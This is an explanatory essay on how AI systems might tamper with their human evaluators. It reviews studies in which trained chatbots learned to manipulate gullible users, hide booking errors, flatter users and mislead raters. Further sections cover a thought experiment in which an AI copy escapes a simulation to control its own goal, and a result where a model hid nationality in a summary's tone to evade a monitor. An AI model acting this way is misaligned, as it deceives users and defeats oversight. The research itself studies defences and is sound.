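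Finally, the designers might rule out particular methods, such as drugs or lies. Yudkowsky expects a very capable AI to search for methods they left off the list.

These arguments are convincing for repairs that keep the table, but they don't rule out other designs. If the AI scored every future by what the programmer wants today, the bottom row would fall from 60 to 0, because today's programmer doesn't want Y. This is the observation-utility approach again, and it would ignore any later change in what the programmer wants, even a wise one.

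### Four ways to score one person's life

Carroll and colleagues developed a mathematical model for choosing between such standards. Reinforcement learning usually uses a single, fixed reward function. Their model adds the person's cognitive state θ, which covers anything in the person that affects evaluation, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. The AI's objective must therefore specify which θ's reward function to use for each step. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under R_θ for every θ that the person could reach.

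Their main example is Bob, whose AI can either leave him alone or show him conspiracy theories. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone turns him back. The original Bob scores each step at 10 if the AI leaves him alone and at −100 if it shows him conspiracy theories. The converted Bob scores the same steps at −100 and 100. Over three steps, the totals are:

| Whose standard scores each step | Leave Bob alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
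| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob as he was at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at that step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 30 | 300 |
| Bob as he would have been without the AI | 30 | −300 |

By the standard of the moment, converting Bob scores −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one. With only two steps to go, the AI would leave him alone, because converting him would total 0 and leaving him alone would total 20. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple worlds with two possible reward functions and a one-way change between them. If the changed person can be kept more satisfied on average than the unchanged one, an AI that follows the standard of the moment will cause the change whenever it plans far enough ahead. Limiting how far ahead the AI plans doesn't reliably solve the problem, though. Clickbait, for instance, gets clicks immediately but loses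 a website its readers' trust later, so only a system that looks ahead has reason to avoid it.

By the final standard, conversion pays even in a single step, because the converted Bob looks back and approves of his own conversion.

The other two standards protect Bob if he is still his original self when the AI meets him. If somebody else has already converted him, the initial standard requires the AI to keep him converted, and to restore his converted views if he begins to doubt them.

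These standards also work badly for Derek, a character that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if poetry won't make him happy. He would never pursue it on his own, but his AI could motivate him to. Once he is a poet, he hates the life and scores every step −10. An AI that follows his initial standard makes him a poet and keeps him one. An AI that follows the standard he would have had without its influence does the same, because he would have gone on wanting to be a poet. An AI that follows his standard of the moment doesn't push him to become a poet, although this standard ruins Bob.

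Carroll and colleagues count Derek's fate as a failure, but concede that readers may disagree. Some people choose an ambition over their own happiness, and an assistant that quietly let the ambition drop would also be making a choice for Derek.

### Fixing who "we" are

Moral philosophers face the same choice when they define value as what we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, as David Lewis did in 1989. If "we" means whoever is alive at the time, an AI could make iron atoms valuable by giving everyone a deep love of them. To avoid this, a defender of the theory can take "we" to mean people as they actually are. A future full of iron then counts as bad, however much its inhabitants enjoy it, because we are not disposed to value it.

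Lewis doubted that this repair achieved much. The worry is that what is good should not depend on accidents of human psychology. Fixing "we" makes the worry harder to state, because we can no longer say that iron would have been good if we had loved it, but our actual psychology is still an accident.

The repair is more useful to an AI designer than to a philosopher, because it removes the AI's reward for changing people. But it also preserves people's mistakes. If designers in a society that accepted slavery had fixed the standard to their own judgements, their AI would have treated abolitionists as a fault in the evaluation. Lewis's ideal conditions partly avoid this problem, since people who are wrong today may already be disposed to change their minds if they learn more, but the designers would then have to specify what counts as learning.

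Yudkowsky rejects a theory close to Lewis's, on which "I should do X" means that I would try to do X if I were fully informed. He thinks "right" names a fixed question, or a fixed framework of questions, such as how to keep one's people from harm and how everyone can have more fun. A moral argument can change a person's deepest values, and even what the person accepts as a moral argument, but all such changes grow from a particular starting point. This view fixes only where reflection begins, so it could in principle allow for abolitionists and exclude iron. To use it, an AI would have to work out where a person's reflection would lead if nobody steered it.

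### Training on users' approval

The examples of Bob and the programmer assume an AI that plans to change people. Training on human approval might produce similar behaviour without such a plan, because it reinforces whatever people rate well. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs up or down. After each round of conversations, training made well-rated replies more likely. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings tested.

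| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip with a broken tool | No mention of the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | A user who tries it and has a good time | To leave out the dangers, so that more users try it |
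| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly with even extreme views |

Only the advice setting closely resembles the case of Bob. Its users arrived undecided, the chatbot's replies led them to act, and the experience made them rate the rest of the conversation more highly. In the therapy and political settings, the chatbot mostly exploited wishes and opinions that users already had, and in the booking setting it hid evidence from users. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic, so their evidence is weakest for the most worrying kind of tampering.

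In one version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The chatbot learned to recognise these users and encourage them, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the original model, so a developer who relied on average scores would have missed the problem.

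Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm. Mixing in safety training, even when it made up 75% of the data, did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, although it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. They also used a second language model to remove conversations it judged harmful before the chatbot learned from them. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from lying about its bookings, but it learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by questioning whether they should visit New York in such weather. When the designers blocked one method, the chatbot learned another, as Yudkowsky's argument predicts, although this chatbot was far from superintelligent.

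The experiment involved no real users. It also provides little evidence about long-term influence, because training became unstable in exploratory runs of up to ten steps and produced no more harm than in runs of one or two.

### Training on raters' approval

Companies more often train on the judgements of paid raters, whom the model usually knows nothing about. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this kind of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes errors harder for people to catch. The training rewards only approximated human approval, but people judged the results. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. Another model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to test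 each one.

| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, with a reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Questions, with a reward model trained on general chatbot votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programs, with a reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

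The outputs were barely more correct than before. The question-answering model had learned to support wrong answers with consistent arguments and believable invented statistics. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the few tests that evaluators typically tried.

However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for this experiment. The training program cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered. The reward models never received the passages, so they could reward a persuasive argument but could not check whether it was true. Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had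 stayed near 50%. When they brought back the shortened passages but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, although the model no longer gained reward while becoming less accurate.

They reran only one of the three training setups and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. Wen's evaluators did accept more wrong outputs, so the experiment still shows that a model can become more convincing when it has no way to become more correct, but it is poor evidence that ordinary training on raters' approval has this effect. The critique also weakens the case made by Williams and colleagues, who cited the human evaluations to support their own simulations. Micah Carroll worked on both those simulations and the critique. The critique accepts that optimising for users' feedback has led to misleading behaviour in real products.

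### Flattery in current models

The best-known cases from real products involve sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, a 2026 position paper, notes that OpenAI withdrew updates that had made its models overly flattering, and attributes the flattery to training for short-term approval. Other recent research suggests that such training is only part of the cause.

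*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three small open models after each stage of training. When the models had only learned to predict text and imitate example conversations, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. One of the larger increases came from a stage that did not use people's preferences. OLMo 3 went from siding with users' opinions 82% of the time to 94% after training that rewarded it for answers a program could check.

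Preferences vary a lot depending on who gives them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how much more often people chose a more agreeable answer over a less agreeable one than the reverse. The difference was 10.6 points in one dataset, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on chatbots' answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which collected choices from people in five countries. When users made unjustified moral claims, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's participants slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A developer can therefore reduce the reward for flattery by choosing whom to ask and how.

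Models flatter users more when they have information about them. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the question raised the rate of unjustified agreement by about 7 percentage points. A friendly manner can have a similar effect. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) estimates that such training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 points when users stated a belief.

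Agreeing with people exploits their existing standards, which is very different from giving them new ones. But sycophancy may also change people. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which people who used sycophantic models became more extreme in their attitudes, more overconfident and more dependent. Together, these findings make it likely that models influence evaluators by accident. There is much less evidence that current models change users' standards in order to get better ratings, and it comes mainly from the simulated advice setting.

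### Telling persuasion from tampering

Designers cannot simply forbid influence, because tutors and therapists are useful precisely when they change people. Carroll and colleagues propose a unanimity test, under which a policy is acceptable only if every version of the person that could come about rates it at least as highly as having no AI at all:

E[total R_θ under the policy] ≥ E[total R_θ if the AI does nothing], for every reachable θ.

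The AI picks an acceptable policy such that no other acceptable policy is better for one version of the person without being worse for another. Bob is safe under this test because his original self rates conversion far below being left alone.

The test also blocks much influence that people might welcome. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone while an AI trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. When she is tired she doesn't want nudges, but when she is energetic she wants to be nudged even at times when she is tired. The scores are the same as Bob's, so the trainer isn't allowed to nudge her. The test also gives a veto to versions of a person who may never exist. If an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, it isn't allowed to offer him a fact-checking service that he would hate as a conspiracy theorist, even if it never shows him a conspiracy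 theory.

Another proposal is to let people evaluate changes in themselves. Diana could sign up for nudges on an energetic morning, and Bob could ask his AI never to convert him. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding such preferences to their model. This would help when a person's different selves agree about the change, but if they disagree, as the two Bobs do, somebody still has to decide whose wishes count. Favoring the earlier self would bring back the problem with the initial standard, under which a converted Bob can never leave.

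Designers could also judge how an AI persuades people instead of the result. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do something similar for flattery. Their automatic grader first classifies a user's claim as valid, false, disputed, a matter of values or impossible to verify, then judges whether the model should have agreed with it. The grader matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 examples. A similar check on an AI's own statements would let it teach Alice true facts about nutrition but stop it from telling the observer that plums are apricots.

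However, checking that the assistant's statements are accurate is not enough. The chatbot in the advice setting made harmful choices more attractive partly by leaving out their dangers, and an assistant could ease Alice's worries about her health without saying anything false. To catch such cases, a check would also have to cover whether Alice had heard what mattered to her decision, and whether she would still accept the change in her views if she knew how the assistant had caused it.

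## Can the goal refer to an evaluation that never takes place?

An AI cannot mislead, flatter or wear down an observer who never exists the way it could a real one, so designers could define the goal by a hypothetical evaluation. An example is the judgement the apricot observer would reach after a year of undisturbed thought with every relevant fact available. Counterfactual learning already uses what people would have said if the AI had followed a safe policy. The proposals below also idealise the judges.

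The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity. The EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance by what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives the utility of a possible world w as

U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection.

Such a function can be definite even if nobody can calculate it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares it to the number of primes below some enormous number. The definition is short and exactly one number satisfies it, but no computer will ever finish the count. Nobody can change that number by rewiring anything, and designers want the verdict to be protected in the same way.

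### Extrapolating what humanity wants

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who asks for box A because he guesses that it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Fred chooses box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. An AI could extrapolate much further, to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes largely agree, which is why the volition is called "coherent".

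Coherence depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak and confused one held by 60%. Preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons that nobody today can understand. The AI should not fill everyone's life with cheesecake on that basis, but it probably should stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

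The essay contains almost no mathematics. Yudkowsky names three quantities, which he calls ad hoc: spread (how unpredictable a volition is), muddle (how far it contradicts itself) and distance (how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are today). He does not specify a procedure for turning facts about people into a volition. To use such a procedure, the AI would have to locate the people and obtain at least an approximate model of their minds.

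When spread and muddle are too high, a young AI of this kind leaves the problem pending instead of guessing, and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way. This is a sensible precaution, but calling a programmer brings back a real person whom the AI could influence.

### A person with an unlimited computer

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) aimed for an exact definition. He thought it was the first precise goal that would not obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

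The discussion under *Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano's summary, describes the parts. H is a mathematical description of one particular human brain. T is an imaginary computer with unlimited power, which the designers can specify exactly, for example as a Turing machine. The hypothetical person works at T for as long as necessary and then outputs a number, probably by writing a formula for how good the real world turns out to be. The AI tries to make this number, U, high.

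The designers have to locate only one brain. They supply brain scans, and the definition describes a search through possible models for one that explains the scans. Nobody ever carries out this search, so the AI has to reason about its result. We cannot run H and T either, but we can be fairly sure that the person at the computer would disapprove of torture, and an AI that reasons as well as we do should reach the same conclusion.

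One commenter doubts the last step. Suppose the designers replace the brain scans with a cryptographic hash, a short string from which nobody can feasibly recover the data. The definition still picks out the same person, because it can include a search for scans that match the hash, and we still know that the person would disapprove of torture. But the AI could not infer that disapproval from the definition. So people may be able to draw conclusions about U that the AI cannot. Christiano replies that the AI could use people's own understanding of one another, or simply ask them. The commenter answers that it is unclear what the AI would ask, since nobody can define "torture" formally.

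A present-day language model would start with far more knowledge of people than this objection assumes, but it would still have to connect that knowledge to the formula. Until it did, it might gather resources for the calculation without knowing that the damage this causes lowers U. Another commenter worries that the AI might "eat the universe" to compute its goal.

### Questions to a person in the past

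Tamsin Leake's proposal, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), starts from a real event. A computer generates a large random file, called the question, and a user has a fixed time, such as a week, to write a file in reply. The designers launch the AI only after this. Its goal refers to what the user would have written if the question file had contained something else.

In *an Evangelion dialogue explaining the QACI alignment plan*, Leake explains that the hypothetical file might contain a request for a good way to score the AI's possible actions. The user works on this for a week and writes down the results, which become the question for another hypothetical week. The chain ends when an answer contains a finished formula that gives each action a score between 0 and 1. Leake regards this as an implementation of coherent extrapolated volition.

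The interval comes before the launch, so no physical action by the AI can affect it. The AI also doesn't choose the questions. If it did, it could pick one that manipulated the user into giving a convenient answer.

Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, do not try to describe the user mathematically. They describe how to find a file in a universe and replace it. Their definition ranges over possible universes, treated as computations, and looks for pairs of programs f and g such that

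f(ω) = (b, τ) and g(b′, τ) = ω′.

Here ω is a state of the universe, b is the question file, τ is everything else, and ω′ is a state in which the user finds the file b′ instead. The definition gives more weight to simpler and faster programs, and to pairs for which ω′ shares more of its past with ω. It then takes the answer from the future of ω′. A valid answer must carry a signature of 2^31 bits, about 268 megabytes, that depends on both the answer and the question, so that stray data is not mistaken for an answer.

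The formula therefore has to locate our universe, the question and the answer. To help, the designers add two large files that identify our world, one made before the question and the other after it. These files could include a copy of Wikipedia.

No computer could evaluate the formula, so the AI has to guess. Leake argues that it can, because people already make guesses like this. The whole history of the universe determines what somebody in a particular room is thinking about, yet we can guess that he is more likely to be thinking about his father than about the pope's uncle. The AI guesses which action would score well, outputs it and halts. Leake expects this one action to build and launch a better AI.

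This last part of the plan is risky. The AI's goal concerns only the score of its output, and Leake says it would take over the world to get more computing power if it could, so the designers must confine it until it answers. A commenter adds that the AI probably has to be strongly superintelligent before the scheme works. If so, designers couldn't start with a weak version and strengthen it gradually.

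### An AI inside its own utility function

Demski showed in 2017 how an AI might tamper with a hypothetical verdict without any physical access to it. The case appears in the essay that separated the easy problem of wireheading from the hard one, and it runs as follows:

1. An AI tries to do what an imaginary human society would judge best after deliberating under ideal conditions.
2. The AI cannot simulate this society, so it estimates what the society would decide.
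3. The society works out that it is a thought experiment whose verdict will guide action in the real world. To understand that world better, it builds a simulation of it.
4. The real world contains the AI, so the simulation contains an exact copy of the AI.
5. The copy, suppose, can break out of the simulation and control the society's decisions.
6. The AI knows that the copy will choose as it does. If both choose to take control, the society will endorse a goal that is as easy as possible to satisfy, and the AI in the real world will satisfy it.

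The copy is plausible. Christiano expected that the people inside the definition might simulate the original AI on purpose, and could watch it reasoning about them while they decided how to reward it. A commenter under his summary raised much the same danger as Demski. Another commenter replied that the deliberators should take no input from the AI and should not run it, at least until they are powerful enough to do so safely. The deliberators may well be that careful, but Demski prefers an AI whose safety does not depend on what they do.

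The society's verdict is a mathematical result, as fixed as the number of primes below a given number. The AI's choice doesn't cause the verdict, but it does affect how likely the AI should think each possible verdict is. This is because one step in the calculation is the copy's choice, which is the same as the AI's own, and the AI doesn't know how that step comes out until it has decided. When it considers taking control, it has to suppose that the copy does so too, which makes an easy verdict more likely.

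Demski and Garrabrant point out that traditional models treat an agent as cleanly separated from its environment. A real agent has to reason about itself as part of the world, and here it is also part of its own utility function.

Whether this link gives the AI a motive depends on its decision theory. An agent using evidential decision theory chooses the action with the highest expected utility given that it takes that action, so it considers everything the action is evidence for. An agent using causal decision theory considers only what the action would cause and treats everything else as fixed.

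Suppose, with invented numbers, that the society left to itself would set a demanding standard, by which the AI expects to score 0.6. A copy that took control would install a standard that gives every world a score of 1. There is an even chance that the society builds a copy and that the copy succeeds if it tries. In the real world there is no simulation to break out of, so an attempt wastes effort and lowers the AI's score under the demanding standard to 0.55. By evidential reasoning, honest work is worth 0.6, and an attempt to break out is worth

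0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.55 = 0.775.

The AI makes the attempt, although nobody in the real world benefits.

### Ignoring one's influence on the goal

Demski suggests that the AI should ignore any influence of its choice on its estimate of its own utility function, and consider only its influence on the real world. In the example, let p be the AI's probability for the easy standard, and keep p the same whichever action the AI considers. The values are then

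honest work: p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0.6

attempt to break out: p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0.55

Honest work is better by 0.05 · (1 − p), so the AI prefers it unless it is certain that the easy standard applies. The copy reasons the same way and leaves the society alone.

This resembles the indifferent agent that Armstrong describes, which maximises one utility function before a change and another afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. It also resembles causal decision theory, since an action in the real world does not cause a result in mathematics. But causal decision theory may not be enough. An exact copy has the same evidence as the original, so the AI may be unable to tell which it is. If it might be the copy, then breaking out might cause the easy verdict, and a causal reasoner would count that as a benefit, so the AI needs an explicit rule to ignore that benefit.

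Demski said only that the remedy seemed right in this case, and the same essay gives a reason for doubt. The observation-utility design solves the easy problem with one change, but Demski saw no comparable change for the hard problem and used Armstrong's work on indifference to illustrate the difficulty.

The rule is also hard to state precisely. An AI changes its estimate of the ideal verdict when it studies people or thinks for longer, and if it ignored that influence too, it would have no reason to learn more about its goal. Designers would have to separate finding out the verdict from helping to determine it, but the AI does both at once when its own choice is a step in the calculation.

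### Picking out the wrong process

A formula can also refer to something its designers never had in mind. In *Hazards for formal specifications*, Christiano (2011) considers definitions based on the simplest program that reproduces a person's behaviour. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best such program may consist mainly of that description, which isolates nothing about the person. If an agent with far greater resources is simulating the person, the definition may pick out the simulator, and the goal would then depend on the simulator's values instead of the person's.

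QACI avoids describing a person but can still find the wrong file. *QACI the problem of blob location* weights each possible location by the chance that the file is there, which might be 40% for one place and 25% for another. Leake distinguishes two kinds of error. In a naive mislocation, QACI picks up irrelevant data by chance. Leake hopes these errors will behave like noise, because the final score averages over all the locations and the correct ones should outweigh the rest. In an adversarial mislocation, QACI picks up a forgery. A hostile AI that appeared later, on Earth or elsewhere, could fill its surroundings with files that look like signed answers but contain its own goals.

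To exclude such forgeries, Leake and Persson's definition gives preference to the matching answer closest in time to the question. This should work against an AI that appears years later, but it does not help if somebody launches a dangerous AI during the hypothetical week itself. That AI could tamper with the evaluation even though both are hypothetical. Leake lists this among the unsolved problems.

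An outsider might also use threats. A commenter under *An argument against indirect normativity* grants that a distant attacker could take over an AI through blackmail, and that nobody yet knew how to describe an agent immune to it. The commenter adds that AIs whose goals do not refer to ideal reflection face the same danger, as do causal reasoners if they meet agents who can make credible commitments. The danger is therefore a poor reason to prefer a different kind of goal. Leake and Persson consider combining the scores with a bargaining rule that reduces the power of threats.

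### Deliberators who go astray

Even the right person may give a bad answer. One commenter on Christiano's proposal imagines spending a lifetime in a box to settle a single moral question, becoming resentful or mentally ill, and answering wrongly out of spite. The commenter also fears that someone with unlimited computing power would create attractive company and put off the work forever. Christiano replies that the person would probably begin by making a pleasant environment and a community of colleagues, who could be simulated copies of real people. But that would require one person to found a society, keep it productive and stop everyone's values, including their own, from drifting, which another commenter considers far too hard.

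Christiano concedes that values might change in other ways. The person would soon realise that they were in a hypothetical situation, and might come to care more about hypothetical people. If people's real values are largely selfish, that person might even direct the AI to serve their own interests instead of ours.

QACI handles boredom better, because each hypothetical week begins with the same rested person and only the notes accumulate. Leake also suggests running many chains side by side. If a truck hits the user in one chain, users in later weeks can notice the missing answer and continue from another chain. This protects against accidents but not against a mistake the user always makes, because every chain relies on the same user.

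The result of deliberation may also depend on its starting point. Yudkowsky acknowledges that different satisfactory definitions of volition might lead to different final definitions, each stable by its own standards, although they might also converge. He suggests that the AI could survey the possible starting points and see whether one result stands out as best. But the programmers have to give the AI a procedure for judging which is best.

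Careful reflection also doesn't guarantee decent values. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) argues that an AI which learns its goals by making its beliefs and desires cohere is more likely to be ethical than Bostrom thinks. But he also reports a counterexample from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, a thoroughly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering. Yudkowsky's proposal offers some protection against such a person, since the rest of humanity would strongly oppose their wishes. Christiano's and Leake's proposals start with one individual. Leake expects a reasonable user to ask for a world in which everyone can reflect and choose their own values, but the outcome still depends heavily on whom the designers pick.

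## Is it safer to rate proposed actions than their results?

A goal defined by ideal reflection requires somebody, at least hypothetically, to judge the entire future of the world. Christiano expects that the first AI systems people build will not need such a powerful judge. In Arbital's 2014 essay *Approval directed agents*, he describes an AI called Arthur and its human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, perhaps for a few hours at his desk, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. A few hours would give Hugh's values much less time to drift than endless reflection would.

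Arthur plays the chess moves that Hugh thinks are good, whereas an AI built to win plays the moves that lead to wins, whether or not anyone understands them. An action has to look good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of the decision. Christiano suggests ways to raise this limit. Hugh's rating is hypothetical, so Arthur can consider what Hugh would say with more time, more computers or a team of assistants. Hugh could also rate small decisions, such as which lines of play to examine, and Arthur could help design a better overseer for its successor.

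### When the rating arrives

Suppose the apricot AI considers rewiring the observer's button and leaving the plate empty. The two methods of rating then run as follows:

| Time | The observer rates the proposal | The observer rates the result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9:00 | The AI proposes to rewire the button | The AI rewires the button |
| 9:05 | The observer reads the proposal and rates it 0 | The rewired button sends a rating of 1 |
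| 9:10 | The AI learns from the 0 | The AI learns from the 1 |
| 9:15 | The AI acts | |

Rewiring at 9:15 could not change what the AI had already learned at 9:10. In the right-hand column, the rewiring comes first and produces the rating that rewards it.

This protection covers only the rating of the action itself, so rewiring the button today can still raise tomorrow's ratings. Say honest work earns 0.8 a day for ten days, or 8 in total. An AI that rewires the button on the first day earns 0 that day and 1 on each of the other nine, for a total of 9. An AI that adds up future ratings therefore still has a motive to tamper. Arthur has no such motive because it compares actions only by the rating each would receive.

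Arthur may also learn what counts as approval from ratings that people enter later, in which case the order of events no longer protects it. Christiano describes a case in which Arthur's response to expected fake ratings gives someone the chance to enter them. For example, an intruder might plan to enter top ratings for unlocking the door. If Arthur foresees this, unlocking the door has the highest expected rating, so Arthur unlocks it and the intruder comes in to enter the ratings.

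### Rating an action the AI did not take

An AI that takes many actions a minute cannot wait for a person to rate each one. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, propose a method that allows ratings to arrive after the AI has acted. In each situation s, the method draws two actions independently from the AI's policy π. The AI carries out the first, a, while the supervisor rates the second, k, as something the AI might have done in s. The AI receives a rating d and uses it to learn about k:

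θ ← θ + α · d · ∇ log π(k | s).

Here θ is the policy's adjustable numbers, and α sets the size of the change. The last factor is the direction that moves θ to make k more probable, so a higher rating raises k's probability more.

Suppose that action a can tamper with the rating by adding an amount c to the supervisor's true rating, δ(s, k). Because a and k are independent, the average change in θ is α times

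E[δ(s, k) · ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] · E[∇ log π(k | s)].

The final average is zero because the probabilities of the actions always add up to 1, so they cannot all rise at once. On average, the AI therefore learns exactly what it would have learned if nobody could tamper.

The paper includes an example with two actions. The supervisor gives honest work a true rating of 1 and tampering a true rating of 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. If the AI currently chooses each action half the time, the average ratings are:

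| Action rated | If the AI also took that action | If the AI drew its own action separately |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest work | 1 | 6 |
| Tampering | 10 | 5 |

Separate draws spread the extra points evenly over both actions, so honest work keeps its lead of one point.

The proof assumes that tampering raises every rating by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, because some actions may raise only their own ratings. For instance, a persuasive AI might convince the supervisor that persuasion is good. If tampering added 10 only to ratings of tampering, and the AI tampered with probability p, tampering would get an average rating of 10p and honest work would get 1, so tampering would be rated higher once p exceeded 0.1. Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method still works if the AI rarely takes such actions at first, but they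 have not proved it.

Independent draws at each step may not be enough either, because the policy changes during training. When it favours tampering, the AI both tampers and asks about tampering more often, so ratings of tampering include more of the false points. This affected a version of the method based on Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action. The researchers corrected it by making larger updates for actions that the AI rarely asks about. They ran each method 100 times on the two-action example. The corrected method favoured honest work more than 80% of the time in 98 runs, compared with 15 for the uncorrected method and none for a learner that asked only about the action it took.

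### Apples and blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) presents a simulated 3D world for testing such methods. Its mathematical model extends the corrupt-reward decision process by letting the agent ask for feedback on things it has not done. Most simulators send rewards to the agent through a channel it cannot tamper with. In REALab, the distance between two blocks on the floor represents the feedback, and the agent can push, carry or throw the blocks. Moving one block falsifies the next reading, and moving the other falsifies all later readings.

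Uesato and colleagues used a task in which the agent collects small apples worth 1 each, then stands on a sensor to open a door to a large apple worth 10. They counted an episode as tampering if the reading was ever wrong by more than 10.

| What the agent learned from | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewards shown by the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
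| Ratings of its own action (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Ratings of a separate action (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ratings of its own action (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Ratings of a separate action (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% is probably the rate of accidental bumps. Decoupled approval with policy gradients, the update rule given above, matched this rate. But the largest drop came earlier, when the researchers switched from rewards to ratings and had the agent choose each action only for its immediate rating. That agent collected apples as intended and did not seek out the blocks, but it tampered by picking one up when its route passed them.

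The detector failed because the agent learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without being detected. The decoupled agents avoided tampering although their supervisor did not try to punish it. But this supervisor was a neural network that had already learned the task from true rewards, so it could rate each action accurately. The experiment is good evidence that separate draws remove a motive to tamper, but it does not test whether people could supply the ratings, which may be harder when they never see the rated action carried out.

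### One step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, study plans in which an early step sets up a false reward for a later one. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours such plans because it credits each action with the rewards that follow. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), trains the AI to choose the action a in situation s with the highest value of

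r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, explains on the podcast AXRP (2025) that r_I mostly evaluates outcomes, so it is often zero at intermediate steps. The AI can still learn long plans, but the foresight in them has to come from the overseer.

In a causal influence diagram of this method, no path runs from today's action through tomorrow's reward to today's objective. The AI therefore has no incentive to arrange false rewards for tomorrow, even if it knows how. But it may still have an incentive to influence the overseer's current rating.

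The researchers tested MONA against ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, with the same ratings for both methods.

| Task | What ordinary training taught | What MONA taught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Write tests for a program, then write the program | To write trivial tests and code that passed only those | To write more varied tests and better programs |
| Summarise a loan application, then decide from the summary | To hide the applicant's nationality in the summary's tone | To write neutral summaries |
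| Push one box into a hole in view of a camera | To block the camera with one box, then push in both | To push in one box |

In the first task, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) received a reward for writing correct tests, but nobody checked whether the tests covered the problem. When asked for a program to sort a list, the model trained the ordinary way wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already sorted. Its program then returned the list unchanged and passed. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but did better on high-quality hidden tests.

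In the loan task, the researchers built the data so that an applicant's finances predicted the right answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A right answer scored 1 point and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA model averaged roughly this. The ordinarily trained model scored higher, although a monitor penalised any mention of nationality and found almost none. This model described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used the tone to make its decision. When the researchers swapped the nationality labels, its score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score hardly changed.

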